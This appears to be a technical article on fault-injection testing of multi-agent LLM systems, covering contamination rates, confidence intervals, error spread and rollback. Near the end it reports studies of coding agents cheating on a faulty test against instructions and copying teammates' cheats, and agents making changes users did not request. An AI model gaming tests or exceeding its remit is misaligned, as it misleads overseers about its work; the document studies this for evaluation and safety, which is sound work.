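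In Li and colleagues' shared-memory benchmark, a majority-vote rule admitted only 10.8% of the false claims that agents proposed when the model was Llama-3.1-8B. But agents still made 98.1% as many reads while a false claim was available as they did with no filter, because a single admitted copy was enough to expose the same readers.

Correct repairs do not count as contamination. Nor does a retry that produces a valid new update, unless the agent repeats the bad content.

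### What about unclear cases and errors in clean runs?

Suppose the tester failed to save the original patch for 5 of the 60 repairs that looked correct, so nobody can tell whether those five were correct. Leaving them out gives a rate of 45 of 175, or 25.7%. The true rate lies between 25.0%, if all five were correct, and 27.8%, if all five were wrong. A report should give the number of undecided cases and this range.

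Zhou and colleagues excluded runs without complete detection records when they calculated how many failures were silent. Exclusion works well if records go missing by chance. But if the fault can crash the logging software, the missing runs may be the worst ones, and the only safe option is to report the full range of rates possible given the missing runs.

Clean runs matter when the tester counts a general kind of error. If the tester looks only for the exact injected sentence, there is usually nothing to subtract, because that sentence would not appear in a clean run. But a verifier may approve some unsupported claims without any injection, so a count of all such approvals needs a correction:

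excess rate = rate in faulty runs − rate in clean runs

For example, if the verifier approves an unsupported claim in 60 of 180 faulty runs and 18 of 180 clean runs, the excess is 33.3% − 10.0%, or 23.3 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues correct for task failures in another way, with a measure they call clean-conditional loss:

loss = faulty runs that failed although the matched clean run succeeded ÷ faulty runs whose matched clean run succeeded

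Like the robustness score that Jia and colleagues use, this measure counts some chance failures as damage. If a team solves a task 80% of the time, a harmless fault still registers as a loss of about 20%. The difference between the failure rates with and without the fault would be zero on average.

### How precise is a rate from 200 injections?

An observed rate is an estimate, because another 200 injections of the same kind could give a different rate. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If testers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals should contain the true rate.

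Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the uncertainty of every evaluation score and gives the usual formula, where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of independent trials:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

When *p* is 0, this gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if 200 successes had removed all doubt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For a single rate from independent trials, they recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

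[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The Python library SciPy can do the calculation:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

binomtest(k=86, n=200).proportion_ci(
    confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson")
```

Zhang and colleagues published PatchBoard's fault results without intervals. Multiplying their rates by 200 gives the counts, and the Wilson formula gives the intervals, if the injections were independent:

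| Result out of 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 unauthorised writes committed | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| 86 false claims accepted | 43% | 36–50% |
| 192 loops halted | 96% | 92–98% |

A tester can also choose the number of injections to suit the precision required. *Statistical Fault Injection*, a paper on testing integrated circuits, criticises earlier studies for omitting this uncertainty and discusses how many faults to inject. For a rate near 50%, a common approximation is *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ *e*², where *n* is the number of injections and *e* is the margin of error. A margin of 7 percentage points takes about 200 injections, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,070.

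### Why is an observed zero not proof of zero?

Surgeons face the same problem with a complication they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*: if none of *n* patients has had the complication, and *n* is above 30, the risk could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

For 200 injections, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5%. If the true contamination rate were 1.5%, a test of 200 independent injections would show no contamination about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). The Wilson limit of 1.9% is slightly higher mainly because a two-sided interval divides the 5% between its two ends. Lowering the simple rule's upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 injections with no contamination.

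These limits also assume that the injections are a random sample of the possible faults. Repeating a patch adds nothing to a test of PatchBoard's validator, so injecting 20 different patches ten times each would give an effective sample size of 20 and a Wilson limit of 16%.

Even testing 200 different patches provides no evidence about a fault the tester left out, such as a duplicate key. To establish that the rate is exactly zero for a whole class of faults, someone has to show that the check is correct and that every write passes through it.

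### Why are ten injections into one task worth less than ten tasks?

Results from the same task tend to be similar. For example, if the verifier misreads a difficult source, it may approve several false claims about it. The within-task correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 when two results from the same task are no more alike than results from different tasks, and 1 when all results from a task are the same.

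With *m* injections per task and a within-task correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is:

effective sample size = total injections ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If a tester makes 10 injections into each of 20 tasks and the correlation between injections in the same task is 0.3, the effective sample size is 200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54. The interval around a rate of 43% is then about 31–56%, compared with 36–50% for 200 independent injections.

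| Tasks | Injections per task | Total injections | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling the number of tasks doubles the effective sample size, while doubling the injections in the same 20 tasks adds very little to it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, likewise conclude that a fixed budget is best used on more tasks with fewer repeats. They also give a simpler formula for the standard error, but it treats every run as independent and would make the interval too narrow here.

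A correlation of 0.3 is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions may require tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions draw on several documents. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office-work agents, reports 0.48 from a pilot. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), correlations of 0.37 to 0.55 reduced 712 runs per condition to an effective sample of about 38 to 45. None of these correlations was measured for contamination, so testers should estimate the correlation from their own results.

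That estimate needs enough groups, and runs can be grouped by random seed as well as by task. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how errors build up when an agent reads its own notes, and reused each seed with several models. The seed appeared to account for 2.0% of the variation in results with three seeds, but 68.8% with nine. At 68.8%, all the runs from one seed together carried only as much information as 1.33 independent runs.

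### Intervals for grouped injections

Miller's formula for a clustered standard error adds a term for results that share a group, in this case a task:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *p*)(*s*ⱼ − *p*))

SE is the ordinary standard error. Each *s* is 1 for a contaminated injection and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different injections in the same task. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

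The task-clustered bootstrap, which both *ClawsBench* and Zhou and colleagues use, needs no such formula. For 20 tasks with equal numbers of injections, it works like this:

1. Calculate the contamination rate for each task.
2. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, allowing repeats.
3. Average the rates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. The remaining range is the interval.

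Resampling whole tasks keeps related injections together. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals and clustered standard errors understate the uncertainty in small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task gave reliable intervals at every sample size. The model had an advantage because they generated the data from it, but it is still a sensible choice for a test with few tasks.

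The bootstrap also fails when no contamination is observed, because every resample averages zero. One table from He and colleagues includes both a bootstrap interval of 0–0% for a rate of zero and a Wilson interval of 0–11% for 0 of 30. A tester who finds no contamination in 20 tasks cannot estimate the correlation either. Counting each task once is cautious and gives a Wilson interval of 0–16%.

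### How should two systems be compared?

The most precise comparison gives both systems the same faults in the same tasks. Suppose system A accepts 86 of 200 false claims and system B accepts 70 of the same 200:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 60 | 26 |
| A rejected | 10 | 104 |

The difference is 8 percentage points. If the tester has only the two totals, the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 17.5 points, so the systems might be equally good. Matching the results claim by claim narrows the interval to about 2.2 to 13.8 points, because the 164 claims on which the systems agree no longer add noise. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible.

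These intervals treat the 200 claims as independent. With ten claims per task, the tester should first average the differences within each task. Zhou and colleagues then use a sign-flip test. If the systems were equally good, each task's difference could just as easily have favoured the other system. The test repeatedly reverses the signs of the task differences at random and counts how often their average is at least as large as the observed one.

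Making more comparisons increases the risk of a false alarm. Comparing three systems in pairs on four fault types gives 12 tests. If the systems were identical and the tests independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one test was significant at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues use the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests.

### What if the validator rejects everything?

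Because a validator that rejects every update has a perfect contamination rate, the tester has to submit valid updates too:

false-rejection rate = valid updates rejected ÷ valid updates submitted

A system that rejects every update rejects 100% of valid updates. To measure the rate at which a system rejects valid updates, the tester can use the valid counterparts of the injected faults. The tester should count a rejection even if a retry later succeeds, because the retry takes time and costs money.

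The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes a rule that admits nothing and one that admits everything. The table shows their results with agents based on Qwen3.5-9B, and the last column gives the share of true claims minus the share of false ones.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
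| Language-model judge | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Require two independent sources | 30.6% | 12.7% | −17.9 points |
| Require a recent, authoritative source | 16.1% | 48.1% | +32.0 points |

Only the judge favoured true claims, as shown by the difference between the rates at which each rule admitted true and false claims. This difference would be about zero for a rule that decided at random. Ranking the rules by contamination alone would put admitting nothing first and make requiring two sources look much better than using the judge.

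The difference is a useful check, but it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Jlassi and colleagues point out that in a clinical memory a wrong entry does far more harm than a delayed decision, while urgent advice leaves less room for delay. Reporting both rates lets readers apply their own weights.

### Why not average the fault types?

PatchBoard's contamination rates were 0% for three faults and 43% for false claims. The average, about 11%, doesn't describe how it handled any of them. The average also depends on how the tester groups the faults. Zhang and colleagues counted malformed output as two faults, and counting it as one would raise the average to 14% with no change in the system.

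A weighted average makes sense if the weights match how often each fault occurs in real use, but an injection test does not measure that. In *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999) studied how to estimate a related quantity, coverage, which is the probability that a fault-tolerant computer handles a fault correctly. In stratified injection, testers sample each class of faults separately and need the relative frequency of each class to combine the results.

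Including a halt rate makes an average even more confusing because a higher halt rate is better. If PatchBoard had stopped every loop, the average of its five rates would have risen from 27.8% to 28.6%, wrongly suggesting that the system had become worse. Reporting the 4% of loops it missed instead would make lower better for all five rates. Missed loops and accepted false claims would still need separate figures, because a missed loop wastes calls, while an accepted false claim can mislead later agents.

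### A specimen report

The following invented results are for one system and 20 tasks, with up to ten faults of each type per task. The truncated replies are the batch described at the start of the section, and their rate excludes the five undecided repairs.

| Measure | Truncated replies | Unauthorised writes | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault entered | Model reply | Proposed update | Proposed update |
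| Faults scheduled | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Faults applied | 180 | 196 | 190 |
| Undecided | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Entered committed state | 45 | 0 | 80 |
| Contamination rate (lower is better) | 26% (16–39%) | 0% (0–16%) | 43% (31–56%) |
| Still present at the end | 27 | 0 | 62 |
| Clean runs with the same kind of error | 4 of 180 | 0 of 196 | 19 of 190 |
| Valid updates rejected (lower is better) | 4 of 180: 2% (0–10%) | 12 of 196: 6% (2–16%) | 38 of 190: 20% (11–33%) |

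| Loop measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Loops scheduled | 200 |
| Loops applied | 188 |
| Halted within ten updates of the first repeat (higher is better) | 176 of 188: 94% (84–98%) |
| Slow but productive runs halted (lower is better) | 9 of 180: 5% (2–14%) |

The 95% intervals use the Wilson formula with an effective sample size based on an assumed correlation of 0.3. The interval for unauthorised writes counts each task once because no fault got in.

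A report must state:

- where each fault entered, and how many different faults the tester used
- how many faults the tester scheduled and applied, and how many cases remain undecided
- whether contamination means entry at any point or presence at the end, and how retries and repairs count
- the number of tasks, the injections per task and the method behind each interval
- the error rate in clean runs with the same instrumentation
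- the false-rejection rate, or the false-halt rate for loops
- a separate result for each fault type, with the better direction marked

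## What happens after a fault enters the committed state?

A fault in the committed state does harm when later agents read it, derive new entries from it and act on the results. The contamination rate does not measure this harm, because it counts a false claim that no agent reads the same as one that misleads every later agent. Correcting the original entry does not undo the harm, because the entries derived from it and the effects of the agents' actions remain.

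### Tracing a false claim through the record

Suppose the verifier has wrongly approved c2, which gives the bridge's opening year as 1923. The extractor now combines c2 with a new source, e6, which gives 1928 as the year the railway station opened. To make the spread traceable, the designers can replace the "source" field with a list of every entry that a claim rests on:

```json
{ "id": "c5", "text": "The bridge is older than the railway station.",
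  "derived_from": ["c2", "e6"], "status": "supported" }
```

To trace the damage, a program starts with c2 and collects everything that lists it. It then collects everything that lists those entries, and continues until it finds nothing new. If the log of outside actions has the same field, the trace covers those too:

| Entry or action | Derived from | If the bridge opened in 1932 |
|---|---|---|
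| c4: "The bridge turned 100 in 2023." | c2 | False |
| c5: "The bridge is older than the railway station." | c2, e6 | False |
| c6: "The bridge opened before the Second World War." | c2 | Still true |
| Email asking the council for a centenary plaque | c4 | Based on a false claim |

As c6 shows, an entry can rest on a false claim and still be true. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and had it store yes-or-no conclusions. After they corrected the wrong facts, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on them needed repair. But with an outdated conclusion still in memory, the assistant answered only 90.7% of later questions correctly, compared with 99.6% once the researchers had removed it.

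The trace depends on the quality of the lists. *MemShift* (2026), which studies how assistants update their memory, notes that a record of what an agent read only approximates what its conclusion depends on. Chae and colleagues instead asked a language model which entries materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, its lists covered half of the dependent conclusions but 95% to 100% of those needing repair. Random lists of the same size and accuracy found about two-thirds of those needing repair. The model's lists worked because they nearly always included enough entries to settle the conclusion, so changes to the omitted entries made no difference. In lookup tasks where each answer leads to the next, almost every link was essential, so little could be left out.

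### How fast does an error spread?

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) measured how a single error spread in six agent frameworks. The researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. An agent counted as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected the notice. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some teams with a reviewer.

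In teams with a central supervisor, errors spread much further when they started with the supervisor. In LangGraph, an error that started there reached every agent, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%. An error in a field that every agent reads would probably spread as it does from a supervisor, so testers should inject some faults there.

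Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those used for infections. Here *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*:

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β**s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. *β* is the chance that one such output passes the error on, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. In teams where all the agents communicate with each other, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. If an agent reads three others that all hold the error, it has a 0.63³, or 25%, chance of avoiding the error for one round. Once it adopts the error, its chance of dropping it is 2.5% per round.

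A rare error should grow at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the agents are connected. For four agents that all read each other, *ρ* is 3 and *βρ* is 1.11, far above the *δ* of 0.025. The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is 0 but an error can still pass from each agent to the next.

The near-total spread shows how an error can propagate once agents trust it, but this is not the usual outcome. Agents tend to treat their instructions as authoritative, whereas a plain false claim inserted as an ordinary message seldom affected the final result in most of the teams and tasks.

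### From a damaged message to a failed task

Zhou and colleagues traced injected faults through to the end of the task. Their October 2026 study covers 100 tasks, including shopping on a simulated website, repairing software and office work. They divided the messages in each team into four kinds:

| Boundary | What the message carries | Faults in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | The task, sent to the first agent | None, because the team might never start |
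| I2 | A request for an action or a tool call | Lost message |
| I3 | A result from a tool or website | None (tested separately) |
| I4 | Evidence for the agent that checks or decides | Missing fields, corrupted content, old message replayed, missed deadline, lost message |

The researchers scheduled 16,200 runs with injected faults, covering six faults, three models, three team layouts and three repeats of each task. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and the researchers excluded the other 318. Of the applied faults, 89.4% had a recorded effect on the team's later work and 80.2% ended in task failure.

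The failure rate includes some runs with correct answers, because some tasks also required the expected evidence to arrive. In one run, the verifier accepted a message with three evidence fields missing, and the run counted as a failure even though its final answer was correct. This standard is stricter than the one most benchmarks apply, but it is reasonable for a system that has to justify its answers.

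Some of these tasks would have failed without any fault. Clean-conditional loss allows for this by counting only the faulty runs whose matched clean run succeeded. For example, if 80 of 100 faulty runs have a matched clean run that succeeded, and 60 of those 80 fail, the loss is 75%. In two of the three team layouts, the loss was 96.5% to 97.2%, depending on the model, so tasks that were too hard even without a fault do not explain the failures there.

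Many failures gave no warning. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the team carries on after the fault, without rejecting it or stopping, and then fails. The overall share of 20.7% hides wide differences between faults:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing fields (I4) | 76.2% |
| Corrupted content (I4) | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed (I4) | 10.0% |
| Lost request (I2) | 2.3% |
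| Lost evidence or missed deadline (I4) | 0% |

A lost message is easy to detect because it leaves an agent waiting, but one with missing fields can be mistaken for a valid message. In a shared record, a strict schema should catch most missing fields, but not corrupted content that still fits the schema.

### Why did a second path help?

In the sequential layout, a worker passes evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that decides. The flat layout is the same, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor receives the worker's evidence, checks it and decides. Under injected faults, the flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential teams in 3.3% and the hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

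The extra link helped because it carried an untouched copy of the evidence. The flat layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's when the main message was lost at I4, and 42.3 points higher when the evidence was corrupted. But when the request was lost at I2, the difference was at most 0.5 points, because the worker never produced any evidence to copy. Five of the six faults in the main experiment were injected at I4, where the extra link helps, so the 53.0% would probably be lower with more faults at earlier points.

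A follow-up test added a check that fetched fresh evidence when the first delivery was faulty, with 18 runs for each condition. The sequential teams succeeded in all 18 runs when the fresh delivery was sound, but in none when the same fault hit it as well. The flat teams succeeded in all 18 runs in both cases because their extra link was still intact. When the fault hit that link too, they failed every time.

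For the bridge record, the report writer would have a second path to the year if it could read e1 as well as the approved claims. It could then detect that c2 gives the wrong year. If the fault had put 1923 into e1 itself, both paths would carry the same error.

### Why contamination and task failure need separate measures

Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra compared the actions of agent teams with their answers in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (April 2026). The study covers 614 pairs of clean and faulty runs on 32 GAIA tasks, all with attached files. The researchers damaged the information that agents had extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or changing numbers.

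They reduced each run to a sequence of events, such as which agent worked next and which tool it called. The difference between two runs is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. The result ranges from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for completely different ones.

| | Same answer as the clean run | Different answer |
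|---|---|---|
| **Similar steps** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different steps** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In one of the runs with different steps and an unchanged answer (40.3%), stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the work from three steps to nine. The median run in this group used 1.5 times as many tokens as its paired clean run. In one of the runs with similar steps and a changed answer (15.3%), a watermark on an image left the steps unchanged, but the final list of fractions was too short. Runs in this group used about as many tokens as clean runs, so monitoring token use would not reveal them.

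Mazhar and colleagues describe the 40.3% as runs that recovered the correct answer, but their definition requires only that the answer match the clean run's, which may be wrong. Some of the changed behaviour is also ordinary variation between runs. When the team repeated clean runs of 20 tasks, most pairs were identical, but the average difference was 0.05.

A tester has to check both the answers and the steps, because checking only the answers would miss the 40.3% and checking only the steps would miss the 15.3%. If the agents share a record, the tester also has to check that record. Zhou and colleagues ran a small test of evidence faults in which the flat teams completed every task, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs.

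### Preventing, withdrawing and repairing an error

Keeping an error out, ceasing to believe it and repairing its effects are different achievements, and a system can manage one without the others.

| Achievement | On the bridge record | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The verifier never approves c2 | Faults kept out, as a share of applied faults |
| Withdrawal | The verifier changes c2 to "unsupported" | Faults later withdrawn, as a share of those that entered |
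| Repair | c4 and c5 are no longer approved, and the council has a correction | Faults with no wrong entry or uncorrected action left, as a share of those that entered |

Withdrawal is often the easiest of the three, and nearly all the SSCBench agents that saw the contrary evidence late managed it.

Detecting an error also achieves little if nothing removes it. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has confirmed, and returns contradictory ones to the sender. In its strictest mode, the layer kept the error out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. In a separate test, they left detection running but turned off the blocking and returning of messages, and the figure was 3.1%, almost the same as the 2.2% with no protection.

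### How does rollback work?

The simplest repair restores a copy of the record from before the error. On the bridge record, this would remove c2, c4 and c5, but also c6 and any unrelated work since then. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme version, clearing the whole memory, on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had led to a wrong answer. This produced a correct answer in only 40.7% of cases and destroyed every sound memory.

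Their own method is more selective:

1. Start from the entries already identified as faulty, and trace everything that depends on them.
2. Keep any dependent entry that also has support from a trusted source.
3. Delete the faulty entries, and set aside unsupported ones that still carry the false information.
4. Repeat only the steps needed for the final answer.

This produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases and kept all the sound memories. But when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the recovered cases failed. Repeating every step reduced the failure rate to 7.1%, but took an average of 24.0 model calls rather than 5.7. The benchmark also provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 candidates had other trusted support and the method set none aside.

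Step 2 keeps an entry if it has one trusted source, even if that source supports only part of the entry. The entry saying that the bridge is older than the station depends on both c2 and e6. Because e6 is sound, step 2 would keep the entry even though it is false. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which keeps an entry only if it never depended on the false claim or the system has derived it again without that claim.

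Applying the stricter rule to the bridge record doesn't require deleting anything. The verifier marks c2 "unsupported" and resets c4, c5 and c6 to "unverified", so other agents stop treating them as settled. The extractor can then derive c6 again from c1, which gives the correct year. The verifier should reject c4 and c5, because nothing supports them any more.

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

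### What if the agent has already acted?

Rollback restores the record but can't recall the email to the council. The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as sending a correction or cancelling an order, to offset the earlier one. But the council may already have ordered the plaque, and the correction can also go wrong.

Before compensating, the system has to establish whether the original action took place. If it crashes after sending the email but before logging it, a retry may send the council a second copy. But if it treats an unlogged email as sent, it may miss a failure to send.

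Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested three safeguards against this problem in November 2026:

- A ledger records each action before the system attempts it and again when it is complete.
- A permanent identifier lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and ignore it. An action that has no further effect when repeated is called idempotent.
- Reconciliation asks the receiving system, after a crash, whether the action took place.

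Simple versions without these safeguards repeated the action in 117 of 200 crash and replay tests, while the full version never did. With reconciliation turned off, identifiers still prevented repeats, but in all 100 tests with a crash just after the action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Turning off the ledger and several related functions in another set of tests left all 170 completed actions without a completion record.

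A condition on the request can also prevent repeats. In later tests with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated every alert and ticket update, but they never repeated a change that required the case to be in a particular state. The first request had already changed that state, so the second failed the condition. The "test" lines in the bridge patches work the same way.

The full version was safer but slower, handling about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made the saving of evidence fail, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it did not mark an action complete without proof. The tests repeated 24 constructed cases many times and used a receiving system built to honour the identifiers. A real mail server may not honour them, and the council would then still get two emails.

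### Is rejecting a proposal enough?

A rejected update never enters the committed state, so it adds nothing to the contamination rate. But other agents may still see and copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in teams of programming agents. Each problem had one faulty test that code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. The agents shared a record of their teammates' code, labelled accepted or rejected.

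In one experiment by Vaid, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, but Vaid reports no comparison group that saw no cheat. Elsewhere in the study, 6% of agents cheated with an empty record, and 44% did when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Experiments that changed only the cheat's label in the record provide stronger evidence. In those, most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

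Late corrections helped only partly. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. A line stating that an audit had reversed the decision cut this to 68%. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents went on to cheat if the warning came before acceptance, compared with 82% if it came afterwards.

These figures may not apply to false claims, because a copied cheat gives an agent working code for a test it could not otherwise pass, while a rejected date offers no such advantage. Most of the experiments also used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

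The same problem could occur in PatchBoard. Zhang and colleagues give each agent recent rejection feedback about its own patches and about the part of the record it is working on, so an agent may see feedback on another agent's patch. If the feedback quotes the rejected text, the verifier might read that c2 is "supported" in a message explaining why the extractor was not allowed to write it.

A tester can check whether feedback spreads rejected content by rejecting the same proposal in two sets of runs. The feedback quotes the rejected content in the first set and names only the broken rule in the second. If other agents propose or rely on that content more often in the first set, the feedback is spreading it, even though the contamination rate is zero in both.

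## How well do injected faults stand in for real ones?

An injection test measures what happens once a fault occurs, not how often faults occur. Estimating how many bad entries a system will collect in ordinary use takes both numbers:

expected bad entries = updates × natural fault rate × share accepted

Suppose a team proposes 1,000 updates, of which 1% are malformed and 5% contain a false claim. Both natural rates are assumptions for this example. The shares accepted come from the PatchBoard study.

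| Design | Malformed updates accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Structured JSON blackboard | 10 × 0.23 = 2.3 | 50 × 0.66 = 33 |
| PatchBoard | 10 × 0.00 = 0 | 50 × 0.43 = 21.5 |

PatchBoard has a perfect result on malformed output and a much weaker one on false claims, yet it keeps out 2.3 more malformed entries than the structured blackboard and 11.5 more false ones. If 20% of the updates were malformed and only 0.1% false, those figures would be 46 and 0.23. A designer therefore can't tell from the injection results alone which safeguard to improve first.

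The calculation also assumes that the system accepts natural faults as often as injected ones, which may be wrong.

### How often do the faults occur naturally?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known count of real faults. It sorts the problems found in 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into the 14 kinds of the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Repeated steps made up 15.7%, incorrect verification 9.1%, and missing or incomplete verification 8.2%. Agents straying outside their role, the closest match to an unauthorised write, made up 1.5%. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the problems found, not of runs, and can't be used as natural rates in the formula above. The models were also much weaker than current ones: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama.

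Newer counts of repetition vary widely with the definition. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of three agent teams using deepseek-v4-flash and found that repetition was the main problem in 69 (13%). *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) reports repeated calls in 34 of 1,080 runs (3%), although those runs included a monitor meant to correct the agents as they worked. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to Gemini-3-Flash and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Much of that repetition must have been harmless, so these last two rates would be poor estimates of how often real loops occur.

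Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, provide the largest count from everyday work. They used language models to classify about 43,000 sessions with a coding agent at Meta. Some of the problems they counted resemble the injected faults:

| Injected fault | Nearest problem in the Meta sessions | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Repeated tool calls with invalid or missing arguments, or similar errors | 14.0% |
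| Unauthorised write | Changes the user did not ask for | 6.6% |
| False claim | Not counted | – |
| Loop | Repeated actions with little or no progress | 5.2% |

These sessions involved a single coding agent, so a team of agents with a shared record could have quite different rates. The gap for false claims is unfortunate because PatchBoard handled that fault worst. *StateMirror* (2026) found a related error, tool calls based on wrong assumptions about the agent's environment, in 1,931 of 4,398 coding runs (43.9%).

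Testers still have to convert a rate per run into a rate per update. Suppose 14% of runs contain a malformed update and each run has 20 updates. If malformed updates occurred independently, about 0.75% of all updates would be malformed. If each affected run had five, the figure would be 3.5%. Such bunching is realistic. In *StateMirror*, affected runs averaged 5.3 wrong calls when the task failed and 3.1 when it succeeded.

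If a system has a validator, its designers can measure some of these rates themselves. The log of patches rejected during ordinary work shows how often agents send malformed or unauthorised updates. The log doesn't identify false claims, so people have to check a random sample of accepted claims against their sources.

### Faults calibrated to real incidents

Iannillo and colleagues based their fault mix on problems developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and used GPT-4o to classify each thread by what had gone wrong and how long the problem lasted. Explicit errors that persisted until someone fixed them made up 65.6% of the mix.

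The injector has a separate schedule for each kind of persistence. The examples apply the schedules to the bridge record:

| Schedule | Behaviour | Share of the mix | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Affects every call once it starts | 91.3% | Every patch from the extractor has a number where the text belongs |
| Intermittent | Comes and goes over several calls | 8.0% | Some of the extractor's patches arrive cut off, and others arrive intact |
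| Transient | Affects one call | 0.75% | One patch arrives cut off, and the next is intact |

The schedule matters because retrying fixes a transient fault but not a permanent one. In the case studies, agents treated every failure as temporary and kept retrying with slightly different arguments. One agent noted that all its tools had denied it access and that this might be a permission problem, but it continued until it ran out of turns.

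The experiment tested almost only permanent faults. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, six were intermittent and three were transient. An intermittent explicit error, for example, stayed active for about 4.3 calls on average and had a 2.2% chance of firing on each call, so most never fired. The median run made only two tool calls, which further limited the chances for a fault to fire.

The mix of faults that reached the agents also differed from the planned one. Permanent faults that returned wrong but normal-looking output made up 12.5% of the planned faults and 28.9% of those that fired. One reason is that agents kept calling the tool after receiving such output, and each call added another fault. A tester who wants a realistic mix therefore has to check the log of applied faults as well as the plan.

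Even the planned mix reflects the faults developers report rather than those that occur most often, because people are more likely to open a GitHub issue about a fault that persists than about one that disappears on the next attempt. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile and do not present it as an estimate of failure rates in operation.

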